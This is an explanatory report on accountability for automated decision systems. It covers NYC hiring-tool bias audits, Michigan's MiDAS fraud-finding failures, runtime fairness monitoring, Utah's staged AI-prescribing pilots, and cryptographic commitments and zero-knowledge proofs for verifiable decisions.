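Suppose a tool advances 60 of 100 applicants from group A and 50 of 100 from group B, and another 40 applicants didn't state their group. The published impact ratio, which leaves out those 40, is 0.83. But B's true selection rate could be anywhere from 0.36 (50/140) to 0.64 (90/140). The lower limit assumes that all 40 belonged to B and the tool rejected them, and the upper limit that it selected them. If A's rate stays at 0.60, the impact ratio could be as low as 0.60 or as high as 1.07.

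In the audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.80 on this extreme assumption. The figure falls to 28% if the missing applicants are divided among the groups in the same proportions as everyone else. The missing data therefore makes many of the reassuring ratios uncertain, though it doesn't prove that the tools discriminate.

Some audits used no data from real applicants. Employers that don't have enough past data may use test data, which the rules define only as data that isn't historical. About 16% of the reports used test data. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores differ between groups only by chance, so such an audit would give a good result however the tool behaved.

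Several audits also included claims that their data couldn't support. One auditor said that tools had "passed" its standards even when it didn't know the race or sex of the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by this auditor in which a tool had failed.

The city keeps no central collection of audits, so earlier ones are easily lost. Some employers and auditors overwrote the old audit by posting the new one at the same web address. For the 25 audits from 2023, the researchers could find only 13 follow-up audits from 2024, although the law requires a new audit every year if the employer still uses the tool.

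### Who controls the audit

Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and nobody outside has a formal way to challenge the decision. According to Ben Fichter, whose company ConductorAI has audited tools for a few dozen vendors, many employers say their tool isn't covered because it doesn't entirely replace human judgment (interview quoted in NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short*, 2024). That isn't enough to exempt them, since the law can also cover a tool that carries the most weight in a decision. But a regulator would have to look inside the company to prove that the tool does.

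An earlier version of the rules would have required audits of most automated hiring tools. Gerchick and colleagues say the public comments studied in *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) show how industry lobbying shaped the narrower definition.

Employers also choose and pay the auditor. The auditor must have no financial stake in the employer or the result, but it still needs clients, and an employer that expects a bad result can look for a more lenient firm. The market is small, and three firms conducted the audits in 56% of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues found. The researchers suggest licensing auditors and preventing employers from shopping around for a favourable opinion.

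Auditors often depend on software vendors that the law doesn't cover. Most employers lease their tools from these vendors, which hold the trained model and its training data. The city can regulate employers within its borders but not a vendor based elsewhere, so it placed all the duties on employers. Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners who worked with the law. Auditors said they had serious difficulty getting the data they needed, and some worried that the vague rules would let dishonest firms pick favourable data. The researchers concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing system.

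The employer then decides whether to post the result. An audit with a ratio below 0.80 could help the EEOC or a rejected applicant build a discrimination case. Suppose posting it creates a 5% chance of a lawsuit that would cost the employer $1 million, for an expected cost of $50,000. If the chance of being fined for not posting is 1%, even the maximum yearly fine of $547,500 has an expected cost of $5,475. A lawyer might therefore advise the employer not to post the result.

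Some evidence suggests that employers hide bad results. Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Auditors also said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market have ratios below 0.80, which is hard to reconcile with nine low ratios out of 386. One employer removed an audit that showed low ratios in two categories. Wright and colleagues asked why but got no answer. This doesn't prove that employers are hiding bad results on a large scale, because auditors' impressions aren't a count and the employer that removed its audit may have stopped using the tool. But if they are, the published audits make hiring software look fairer than it is.

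If employers had a legal guarantee that published audits would not be used against them, they would have less reason to hide the audits, but applicants who had suffered discrimination would lose useful evidence.

### How the city enforced the law

In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement of the law "ineffective". *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, written by Timko and Schmidt for DCI Consulting, gives the fullest account. DCI is one of the three firms that carry out most of the bias audits.

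The department reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, concerning the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, their data and methods, and how the employers had posted the results. The department didn't use its formal workbook for these reviews or consult the city's technology office. The comparison covers only companies that had published audits, so it doesn't show how many other employers should have published one.

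The department mainly waited for complaints, and very few came. DLA Piper reports that when the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Better call handling would help, but most rejected applicants would still have little to report, because they would need to know that the employer used a tool, that the law covered it and that an audit was missing.

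Wright and colleagues say that the law gives the department no power to start investigations on its own, but the Comptroller found that the department could act without a complaint and rarely did. Timko and Schmidt say that enforcement actions were rare and that the department didn't check whether the companies had fixed the problems. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement actions when they published their study in 2025.

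The Comptroller made 13 recommendations. The department accepted ten fully and one in part. It promised to publish clearer instructions for complaints, train its staff, track each complaint, monitor whether employers renew their audits every year, and consult technical experts. It also promised to interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their tools.

But the department said that it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it lacked the resources to look for it. It declined to study why there were so few complaints, to create a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate all the possible violations the Comptroller had found. Those refusals matter more than the promises about complaints, because an employer that hides its use of a tool is unlikely to attract a complaint.

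Enforcement may have become tougher since then. Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner after the election of Mayor Zohran Mamdani. In April, Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) warned companies to reassess their compliance with the department's rules. By November, the department had a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). Algorithmic decision-making was one of Levine's early priorities, along with pricing and subscriptions, and WilmerHale advised companies to list their automated hiring tools.

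The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October 2026 that Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws. More investigators could find employers that wrongly claim their tools aren't covered, but they can't do anything about a company that is outside the definition or one that posts a very low impact ratio. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* requires a study and a public report on how automated employment tools affect employees.

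### Laws that leave operators less choice

Wright and colleagues would require an audit of any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however much weight the employer said it gave to the result. Two companies using the same CV-scoring program would then have the same duties. Wright and colleagues would also require employers to file their audits in one public collection, and they suggest setting a minimum impact ratio, though any such limit would be somewhat arbitrary.

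Since 2024, the European Union's Digital Services Act has required yearly independent audits of online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users, according to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025). Because coverage depends on size, a platform can't avoid the audit by saying that its staff give an algorithm little weight. But clear coverage solves only one of New York's problems. The same paper describes common difficulties with auditing algorithms, including limited access to data, disagreement about who is a legitimate auditor, and uncertainty about which measure of fairness to use.

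Gerchick and colleagues would make employers register a satisfactory audit with the regulator before using a tool. At present, the regulator has to discover that an unaudited tool exists. With a register, it could compare the tools it finds in use with those on the list, and employers couldn't replace or delete an old audit without its knowledge. The proposal would also require auditors to report how missing data affects the results and to calculate the impact ratio at the cut-offs employers actually use. If a tool had a ratio of 0.92 at the median and 0.43 among the people interviewed, its audit would have to report both figures.

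### The case for audit laws

Wright and colleagues criticize Local Law 144 but see it as a useful first step. They think it is most likely to work inside companies, by making employers measure their results, discuss what their tools do and ask whether they need them. An employer might drop a bad tool before any regulator or applicant knew about it.

Their evidence is one company's reply to their email. The company said it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City, in order to comply with the law. The researchers didn't report checking this independently. Even if it is true, the company was avoiding an audit rather than responding to an audit's findings, and it kept using the tools on applicants in other places. It is also unclear whether applicants in New York were better off, because the human reviewers who replaced the software may have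 been more or less biased than it was.

Evidence that audits improve tools is harder to find. Gerchick and colleagues compared the 13 reports from 2023 with their successors from 2024, but the reports generally didn't give the tools' version numbers, so if a ratio rose from 0.75 to 0.85, a reader couldn't tell whether the vendor had improved the tool or different people had applied.

The law has had a clearer effect on what outsiders can investigate. Researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union compiled lists of the published audits, and the department and the Comptroller drew the 32 companies they reviewed from those lists. Because employers had to publish their audits, outsiders could discover that one audit used random scores and that the city had overlooked most of the possible violations.

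## Harm that occurs before an audit finds it

New York's law requires an audit once a year, and a busy system can make many thousands of decisions between one audit and the next. Even an accurate audit comes too late for the people harmed in the meantime, unless somebody can undo the harm. A short formula gives their number:

people harmed = decisions per week × rate of serious error × weeks until correction

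Suppose a benefits agency's software makes 2,000 decisions a week, each about a different person, and a faulty update makes 2% of them seriously wrong. That harms 40 people a week. An auditor tests the software once a year and, because a limited number of tests can miss a fault, has a 0.8 chance of finding it each time. If the update comes just after an audit, finding the fault takes 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 audits on average:

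52 × 1.25 = 65 weeks

40 × 65 = 2,600 people

This estimate assumes that the agency corrects the software on the day of the audit. Each month of delay would harm about 170 more people. If the update came at a random point in the year, the expected wait would be 26 weeks shorter and the expected number of people harmed would fall to 1,560. But the fault also has a one in 25 chance of surviving two audits, in which case it would harm at least 6,240 people.

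More frequent audits help more than better ones in this example.

| Audit schedule | Chance of finding the fault each time | Expected weeks | People harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 80% | 65 | 2,600 |
| Yearly | 100% | 52 | 2,080 |
| Every three months | 80% | 16 | 650 |
| Every three months | 40% | 33 | 1,300 |

These figures hold only if each audit has an independent chance of finding the fault. An auditor who never tests for a particular kind of fault will miss it no matter how often the audits take place.

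### Scale and permanence

Automation raises the number of decisions made before anyone notices a mistake. An agency might employ 50 caseworkers who each decide 40 cases a week. If one of them misreads a rule, the mistake affects at most 40 cases a week, and a supervisor may notice that the other 49 decide similar cases differently. Software applies the same misreading to all 2,000 cases, so the supervisor has no differing decisions to compare. It can also work through old files that no agency would have paid staff to reopen.

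Money can repair some of the resulting harm. A refund with interest leaves a borrower who was overcharged $300 roughly as well off as if the overcharge had never happened. Courts may also award money for a lost home, years in prison or a death, but it can't undo those harms.

Delay can turn reparable harm into permanent harm. A family may be able to borrow from relatives to cover one week of missed benefits, but may be evicted after missing six months. A yearly audit followed by refunds can be good enough for small overcharges, as long as the operator can trace everyone it overcharged. Decisions that could cause permanent harm must be checked before they take effect.

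### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find people who had claimed unemployment benefits dishonestly. Court records in Justia's *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020) describe a process that the software could complete alone:

1. It flagged a claim that seemed to conflict with other records.
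2. It sent the claimant a questionnaire.
3. It decided whether there was fraud, using a logic tree, which is a fixed series of branching questions.
4. It issued a notice of fraud.
5. It started collecting the money by seizing tax refunds and part of people's wages.

Two of the rules were especially likely to flag honest people. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, MiDAS compared claims with the earnings that employers reported for each 13-week quarter. If an employer didn't give weekly figures, the software spread the total evenly across the quarter. If someone earned $6,500 in six weeks, lost the job and claimed benefits for the other seven, MiDAS would calculate earnings of $500 in every week, so the person would seem to have earned wages while claiming to be unemployed.

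Under the other rule, a claimant who failed to return the questionnaire was found to have committed fraud, according to Justia's summary of the federal appeal *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). Claimants alleged that the agency sent questionnaires only to their online accounts, which many had stopped checking once their benefits ended. The penalties were four times the disputed amount, the highest in the country, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

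The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) describes what happened to Grant Bauserman, a benefits claimant. In December 2014 the agency accused him of fraud and demanded $19,910. He protested in time, but the agency seized his tax refund in June 2015. In September it accepted that he had been entitled to the benefits and had misled nobody, and it later returned the money. Another claimant, Teddy Broe, waited almost 16 months for the agency to reverse its finding.

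Michigan's unemployment system, MiDAS, ran without human backup for 96 weeks, until August 7, 2015, according to Government Technology. The state then reviewed 22,427 of the 53,633 cases MiDAS had flagged as fraud. It found no fraud in 20,965 of the reviewed cases, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The count rose as the review continued. In *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, Charette (2018) reports that more than 34,000 people were wrongly accused, about 350 for every week the software ran alone. He also reports that 85% of 40,195 findings made by the software alone were wrong, as were 44% of 22,589 findings that involved staff.

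The state's auditor general published an audit of MiDAS in February 2016, six months after the agency had stopped using the software without human involvement. The audit found that judges had upheld only 8% of the computer's fraud findings that people appealed, dismissed 64% and sent 22% back to the agency, according to the Associated Press (2017). People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so these figures alone couldn't establish the overall error rate, but the later review found that it was almost as bad.

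One earlier sign was the backlog of appeals, which peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). By July, lawyers for claimants were calling the findings "robo-fraud", Michigan Public (2015) reported. But appeals were an unreliable warning because, as the auditor also found, many of the accused had never received a notice.

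Compensating people took much longer than correcting the errors. Bauserman sued in September 2015, and the state argued first that the claims were filed too late and then that the law didn't allow damages. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that claimants could seek damages for a violation of their constitutional rights. The ruling covered about 40,000 workers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022). That October, nine years after MiDAS started, the state agreed to a $20 million settlement.

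Staff would have discovered the problem if they had reviewed 20 of the software's first findings by hand, because an 85% error rate would have made about 17 of those findings wrong. Anyone who read the logic tree could have objected to treating an unanswered questionnaire as proof of fraud. A rule against collecting money before a hearing would have protected Bauserman's refund, even if the agency had never noticed the fault. By January 2017 Michigan's legislature had passed a bill to ban fraud findings based only on discrepancies identified by a computer. The 44% error rate suggests that adding a person isn't enough unless that person properly investigates the case.

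Australia made a similar mistake on a larger scale with its Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015. The scheme averaged people's yearly income over two-week periods and demanded that they repay benefits when the average conflicted with the income they had reported. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia found that the government had recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 people.

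### When penalties after harm are enough

Acting after harm has some advantages. The economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares liability, under which whoever causes harm pays for it afterwards, with regulation, under which the state sets precautions in advance. A company that expects to pay for all the harm it causes will take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, so liability can produce safe conduct without the state prescribing it. Whether this works depends on four factors.

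One factor is who knows more about the risk. A lender usually knows its customers, data and software better than a regulator does, and a single rule for all lenders would be too strict for some and too lax for others. Both points favour liability over regulation. The lender's advantage shrinks when it doesn't understand its own system, as may happen with a trained model bought from a vendor. A regulator that has seen the same product fail elsewhere may then know more.

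Liability also deters harm only if the operator can pay. Suppose a small vendor has assets of $5 million, and its software has a 10% chance of harming 2,600 people at $20,000 each, or $52 million in all. The expected harm is $5.2 million, so a $1 million trial that would prevent it is worthwhile. But the vendor can't lose more than its $5 million, so its expected loss is only $500,000, and it saves money by skipping the trial. A large bank may not have this problem, and compulsory insurance reduces it for firms that do. A government agency can pay, but the money comes from taxpayers rather than from the officials who chose the software.

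An operator that is unlikely to face a claim has little reason to be careful. If only one victim in ten sues and wins, the operator pays for a tenth of the harm. Courts could in theory multiply each award by ten, but fewer operators could then afford to pay. Rejected applicants often don't know that software was involved, so they are unlikely to sue, which strengthens the case for setting rules in advance. That case is weaker where software logs every decision, because once somebody discovers a fault, the victims may be easier to identify than those of a prejudiced manager who kept no notes.

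The last factor is the administrative cost of reviewing systems before launch compared with handling lawsuits after harm occurs. Reviewing 1,000 systems at $50,000 each would cost $50 million. If ten of them would have caused harm, and each led to a lawsuit costing $2 million, the lawsuits would cost $20 million. This favours acting afterwards, especially for low-risk systems. But one review of a product can cover every employer that buys it. Lawsuits may also never happen when thousands of people lose $300 each, unless they can sue together.

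Shavell concluded that knowledge and running costs generally favour liability, while inability to pay and the chance of escaping a claim favour regulation. The best policy is therefore often a mixture of the two. Penalties after the fact are reasonable for a solvent lender that keeps good records and makes errors it can refund, but much less suitable for a young company whose software makes medical decisions.

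### Monitoring decisions as they happen

An operator that measures outcomes continuously can find harm sooner without having to predict every fault. In runtime monitoring, a second program observes each decision as the system makes it and updates an estimate of how the system is behaving.

*Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) presents monitors that measure fairness while a system is running. A monitor receives each event, such as an applicant's group and the lender's decision, and doesn't need access to the model. After each event, it calculates a range for a measure such as the demographic parity gap. The range contains the true value with a chosen level of confidence, and it narrows as decisions accumulate. One version uses only the observed events, while another also starts from an assumption about how the system probably behaves. In experiments based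 on bank lending and college admissions, both versions took less than a millisecond to update after each event.

The guarantee requires the system to follow a fairly stable pattern, in which the chances of the next event depend only on the current state. Real systems can drift from such a pattern, and a related paper from the same year, *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties*, covers some cases of drift, such as a bank whose lending gradually changes its customers' credit scores.

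Since computing takes almost no time, the wait is mostly for enough decisions to accumulate. Frequent checks also create more opportunities for false alarms. If a fair system has a 5% chance of triggering an alarm each week, independently of other weeks, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is:

1 − 0.95^52 = 0.93

A simple remedy is to divide the 5% among the 52 weeks, so that each week's test has a false alarm rate of about 0.1%. This raises the margin of error from 1.96 standard errors to 3.3. Suppose the lender from earlier examples accepts 60% of group A and 50% of group B, and decides 1,000 applications from each group every week. The weekly margin is about 0.07, so the monitor has an 89% chance of detecting the gap of 0.10 in its first week. It would need about 13 weeks of accumulated decisions to have a 50% chance of detecting a gap of 0.02.

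In the benefits example, an alarm after two weeks and a correction two weeks later would limit the harm to 160 people instead of 2,600. But a monitor can raise an alarm only about what it measures. The lender knows immediately whom it has refused, but it may wait years to learn who defaults. If MiDAS accused every group at the same rate, a fairness monitor would have found nothing wrong. The share of findings that judges overturned would have been a much better measure. Someone also needs the authority to stop the system when the alarm goes off.

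### Releasing a system in stages

Some people will still be harmed before monitoring detects a problem. An operator can limit how many by trying the system on a small group first and expanding only if the results are good. If 2% of decisions had serious errors, a trial on 100 people would harm about two of them. Having a person check each decision before it took effect could prevent that harm.

Utah is using this approach for AI that prescribes medicine. On October 5, 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which its AI can issue new acne prescriptions to adults. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks weekly samples. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial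 Prescriptions* (2026) instead describes the second stage as covering 500 patients, with daily reviews.

The pilot is also limited to treatments that a doctor can usually stop without lasting damage. It covers only creams and other medicines for the skin, and excludes severe acne. Patients check in weekly, and those who aren't improving see a clinician, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

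Each stage can detect different problems. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations in earlier cases. At that rate, the physician would disagree with up to four of the first 100 prescriptions and could change them before the patients received anything. There would be up to 20 disagreements among the next 500, which daily reviews would usually find within a day or so. Not every disagreement is a serious error, since two good doctors may choose different creams. Even if 100 patients had no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3%.

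The final stage is much less likely to catch rare faults. Suppose the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a week, one of them dangerous, and a physician checks 100 at random. The physician has a 10% chance of catching the dangerous one each week, so the first discovery would take ten weeks on average, and ten patients would have received a dangerous prescription by then. That may be acceptable for acne cream but not for a drug that can kill.

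The reviewers aren't independent either. Nolla's chief medical adviser is one of the physicians overseeing the pilot, and the company itself sends the state monthly reports on patient numbers and outcomes.

A further weakness is that the published stages depend on how many patients the AI has treated, whereas another Utah pilot, described by the Utah Department of Commerce, ties its stages to results. In that pilot, the AI must agree with clinicians in more than 98% of the first 250 cases and more than 99% of the next 1,000 before reviews drop to monthly samples. If the AI's true disagreement rate were 3%, it would have about a 13% chance of passing the first test and almost no chance of passing the second.

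Staged release can also slow a project when evidence is limited. In January 2026, the company Doctronic began a pilot in Utah in which AI renews existing prescriptions. About three months after launch, a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident, but outside testers had found weaknesses that a determined user might exploit, and the state had no robust evidence of benefits.

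In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter urging the state to suspend the pilot immediately. State officials replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That is a good answer for the first phase, but it hardly applies to later phases, in which the AI will decide independently while a Doctronic physician remains the named prescriber (Drug Topics, 2026).

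Utah combines these advance checks with liability, much as Shavell recommended. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires Nolla to monitor and minimise risks, and forbids it to disclaim liability to users for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. But the health law professor Michelle Mello told Marketplace, in *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), that courts hadn't yet settled whether the company behind a prescribing AI is responsible in the way a doctor would be. Until they do, a company can't be sure what a harmful prescription would cost it, and patients depend more heavily on the reviews.

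## Proving that announced rules were followed

Utah's regulators rely partly on monthly reports from the company whose AI writes the prescriptions. Many other checks also depend on records that the operator keeps and outsiders can't easily verify. Kroll and colleagues propose designing decision systems to produce evidence that outsiders can check. This evidence would establish procedural regularity, meaning that the operator applied its rule consistently, without requiring the operator to publish the rule or anyone's personal data.

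### What the evidence must establish

The proposal aims to guarantee four properties:

1. The operator used the same rule for every decision.
2. The operator settled the whole rule, and recorded it reliably, before it knew whom the rule would judge.
3. Anyone who has the rule and the inputs to a decision can reproduce that decision.
4. If a decision depends on a random choice, nobody with an interest in the result could control that choice.

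The timing in the second property matters because a corrupt tax authority could guess what a critic's tax return will contain, then write a rule that selects such returns for investigation. The rule needn't name the critic, since giving extra weight to one postcode, one sex and one birth month might be enough to single out one person.

Kroll and colleagues would use software verification, cryptographic commitments, zero-knowledge proofs and fair random choices to guarantee these properties. Designers have to plan for these tools from the start, because they can establish much less when added to a finished system.

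### Software verification

Software verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property for every possible input. For the lender's rule about income and missed payments, the property might be that the program never approves anyone who missed a payment in the past year. Because the program can approve an applicant only after checking that the number of missed payments is zero, this can be proved without testing individual applicants.

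Engineers can obtain such proofs for larger programs in several ways. They can add logical statements to the code and prove each one, or write the program in a tool that requires proofs along the way. If a program has few enough possible inputs, they can test every one. They can also use a compiler (software that translates source code into machine instructions) that guarantees the property in every program it translates. Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but designers can write a program to suit an available method.

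An outsider doesn't have to repeat this work. The operator can supply the proof with the program for the outsider's computer to check, or a trusted body can check the proof and digitally sign the version of the program it approved. But a proof about a program doesn't show that the operator used that program.

### Cryptographic commitments

A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope. The operator publishes a short code that fixes the contents of a secret file, and can later reveal the file to show that it hasn't changed. One common method uses a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short code:

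commitment = H(key, file)

Here H is the hash function and the key is a long random number. The operator publishes the commitment somewhere with a reliable date, such as a newspaper, and keeps the key and the file secret. If a court later orders the operator to reveal both, anyone who receives them can recalculate the commitment and compare it with the published one.

A secure commitment is hiding, which means the code reveals nothing about the file. The random key makes this possible. Suppose a lender commits to a cut-off score between 650 and 749. If it published a code for the score alone, a rival could calculate the codes for all 100 scores and see which one matched. With a random key of 256 binary digits, the rival would have to try about 10^79 combinations of score and key.

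A commitment must also be binding, meaning the operator can't find a different file and key that produce the same code. If the lender changed its cut-off from 700 to 710, the code would no longer match. A company facing a lawsuit couldn't replace a discriminatory rule with a neutral one and claim it had used the neutral one all along.

Commitments can also show whether the operator used the software version that a regulator approved. Many American jurisdictions require certified voting software, but Kroll and colleagues report that election officials have often used uncertified updates.

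An operator can still cheat by committing to a meaningless file or destroying the key. The cheating becomes obvious when the operator fails to open the commitment, but nobody can tell what the operator was hiding. A court could assume that the hidden contents would have counted against the operator, as courts sometimes do when a party destroys evidence. But by then the system may have been making decisions for years.

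### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof solves this problem by showing that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. In a common illustration, Anna has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and a colour-blind friend doubts that they differ. The friend hides the balls behind his back, swaps them or leaves them as they were, and shows them again. Anna then tells him whether he swapped them, and they repeat the test 20 times. If the balls were the same colour, she would have to guess, and she would get all 20 answers right only about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers, the friend can be confident that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

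A proof about a decision also relies on random challenges. The operator turns each step of the calculation into equations and commits to the numbers in them. Random combinations of these equations are then tested, and the test almost certainly fails if any step is wrong.

Kroll and colleagues would have the operator publish three commitments for each decision: A to the rule, B to the applicant's data and C to the decision. The operator then proves that it knows the contents of all three, and that:

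rule in A, applied to data in B = decision in C

An operator that had committed to a meaningless file couldn't produce this proof. Anyone can also check that A is the same for every applicant, which shows that the operator used one rule for all of them. If someone later challenges a decision, a court can order the operator to reveal the rule and the data, and can then check both against the commitments.

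The same method can prove some facts about the rule itself. For example, the software could decide each case twice, the second time with the applicant's sex reversed, and the operator could prove that the two results matched. The operator could also prove that the rule uses certain data only for certain purposes.

These proofs protect secrets so well that they may do little for someone who has been refused a loan. The applicant would know the lender had followed its rule, but not which fact counted against them or how to contest it. An operator with a legal duty to explain its decisions would still have to explain them.

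### Random choices that nobody controls

Reviewers can repeat a lottery draw if they know its seed, the starting value for its random numbers. But choosing the seed fairly is difficult.

State lotteries often pick random numbers in public by drawing numbered balls from a machine. But somebody could rig a physical draw by weighting dice, or by putting some of the balls in a freezer and picking out the cold ones. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes new random numbers every few minutes, but Kroll and colleagues note that some people distrust this source because the institute once approved a random number method that probably contained a secret weakness for American intelligence to exploit.

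Several parties who distrust one another can instead choose a seed together. Suppose a government department, a charity and a university each pick a number from 0 to 99 and commit to it. They then reveal 37, 82 and 15, add them to get 134, and keep the last two digits, 34. If at least one party picked at random, all 100 results were equally likely. Without the commitments, the last party to announce its number could choose one that gave the result it wanted. A real seed would be much longer.

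The last party to reveal its number can still work out the result before anyone else and withhold its number if it dislikes the result. If the organisers then start again, the party's favoured applicant gets a second chance. The organisers therefore need to set a rule in advance for handling refusals, and that rule must not simply allow another draw.

Even if the seed is fair, an official who knows which random number comes next could rearrange the applications so that a friend gets a good number. To prevent this, the operator can fix the order in advance or calculate each person's number from the seed and something the official can't change.

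Kroll and colleagues describe how an employee of the Multi-State Lottery Association rigged an American lottery. He installed software on the system that drew the numbers and used what he learned to buy winning tickets. A draw can also be unfair even when nobody cheats. In the 1969 lottery that chose young American men for military service by birthday, a disproportionate number of those selected had birthdays late in the year.

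### How the visa lottery went wrong

*Accountable Algorithms* uses the US diversity visa lottery as its main example. The lottery offers up to 55,000 visas a year to people from countries with low rates of immigration to the United States. The State Department groups applicants by country of birth into six regions and puts each region's applicants in random order. It then selects people from the top of each list, using a formula based on recent immigration to set the number for each region. Those selected receive visas only if they pass further checks, so the department sometimes selects extra people.

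In November 2010, managers in the office that ran the department's visa software decided to replace the commercial program that had successfully put applicants in order for years. According to the State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa Program Selection Process* (2011), a contractor wrote a new program with a coding error, and the order it produced wasn't random. About 98% of the people it selected had applied on the first two days of registration, which lasted about a month. If people had applied at an even rate, a random selection would have drawn only about 7% from those days. The program also selected several members of the same families.

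The tests had checked only whether each region had the right limit and whether the total number selected was correct, and the results passed both. One company had developed, tested and launched the program, and the department's own independent testing team wasn't involved. The contractor responsible for the old program was preparing to run the old program as usual.

About 22,000 people had been told they had been selected, according to IEEE Spectrum. The State Department cancelled the results because, according to its *Important Notice Regarding the 2012 Diversity Visa Program*, they did not represent "a fair, random selection". It then held a new draw from the original entries. Some who lost their places sued, but a federal court dismissed the case in July 2011.

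Some applicants also suspect that the US government favours certain people or groups. This suspicion can endanger the winners, whose own governments may treat a visa as evidence of secret cooperation with the United States.

Publishing the code wouldn't end these suspicions. Kroll and colleagues say the software appears to take its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could reproduce the draw. Publishing the list of applicants would violate their privacy. The department could publish numbers instead of names, but an official could wait for the draw and then assign a winning number to a friend.

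### A draw that outsiders could check

In the redesigned lottery, the department would publish commitments and proofs instead of its code and the applicants' data. The order of publication matters because an official who knew the seed before the list of applications was final could add an application that was certain to win.

| Stage | What the department publishes | What this prevents |
|---|---|---|
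| Before registration | Commitments to the software and to a secret random number | Changing the software or the number to suit particular applicants |
| After registration closes | A commitment to all the applications | Adding or altering applications after the draw |
| During the draw | A second random number, from a public ceremony or independent organisations | Choosing the winners or repeating the draw until a friend wins |
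| After the draw | The results, and a zero-knowledge proof that the committed software and applications produced them | Using different software or a different list |
| After a challenge | Nothing new to the public, but a court or auditor can see the code, the data and the keys | Hiding an unlawful rule in the software |

The software would combine both random numbers into a seed, then calculate each applicant's place from the seed and a short code based on the application. Rearranging the applications wouldn't change anyone's place. Applicants could also contribute to the seed, for instance by entering a PIN.

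The commitments and the proof alone wouldn't have prevented the 2012 failure. The department could have committed to the faulty program and correctly proved that it had selected the winners. To find the error, someone would have had to check whether the program put applicants in random order, or test it properly. Kroll and colleagues therefore want an oversight body to check that the committed code follows the law, and designers to write the code so that it can be checked.

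Kroll and colleagues also acknowledge that it is harder to prove that every application came from a real person. An official could invent applicants before registration closed and give any winning places to friends. If one applicant in 100 wins, 300 invented applications would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one winner:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

The commitment would include the invented applications, and the proof would correctly show that the software had treated them like all the others. A receipt would let each real applicant check that they were on the list, but wouldn't reveal who else was on it. Kroll and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from secure voting systems, which also have to prevent extra ballots.

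### Proofs about trained models

For a system that learns from data, the operator can commit to the trained model. If the operator changes the model, it has to publish a new commitment, which shows outsiders when the model changed. The main obstacle is the amount of calculation, because a model may perform millions or billions of multiplications for each decision and the proof has to cover them all.

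Three systems from 2024 show what researchers first tried to prove. ZkAudit, from Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, lets an operator prove that it trained a committed model on a committed dataset. The operator can then answer an auditor's question about the data, such as whether it contains a particular copyrighted work, and prove that the answer is correct. The researchers used it on recommendation systems and image classifiers. ZkAudit keeps the weights and data secret but reveals the model's general structure.

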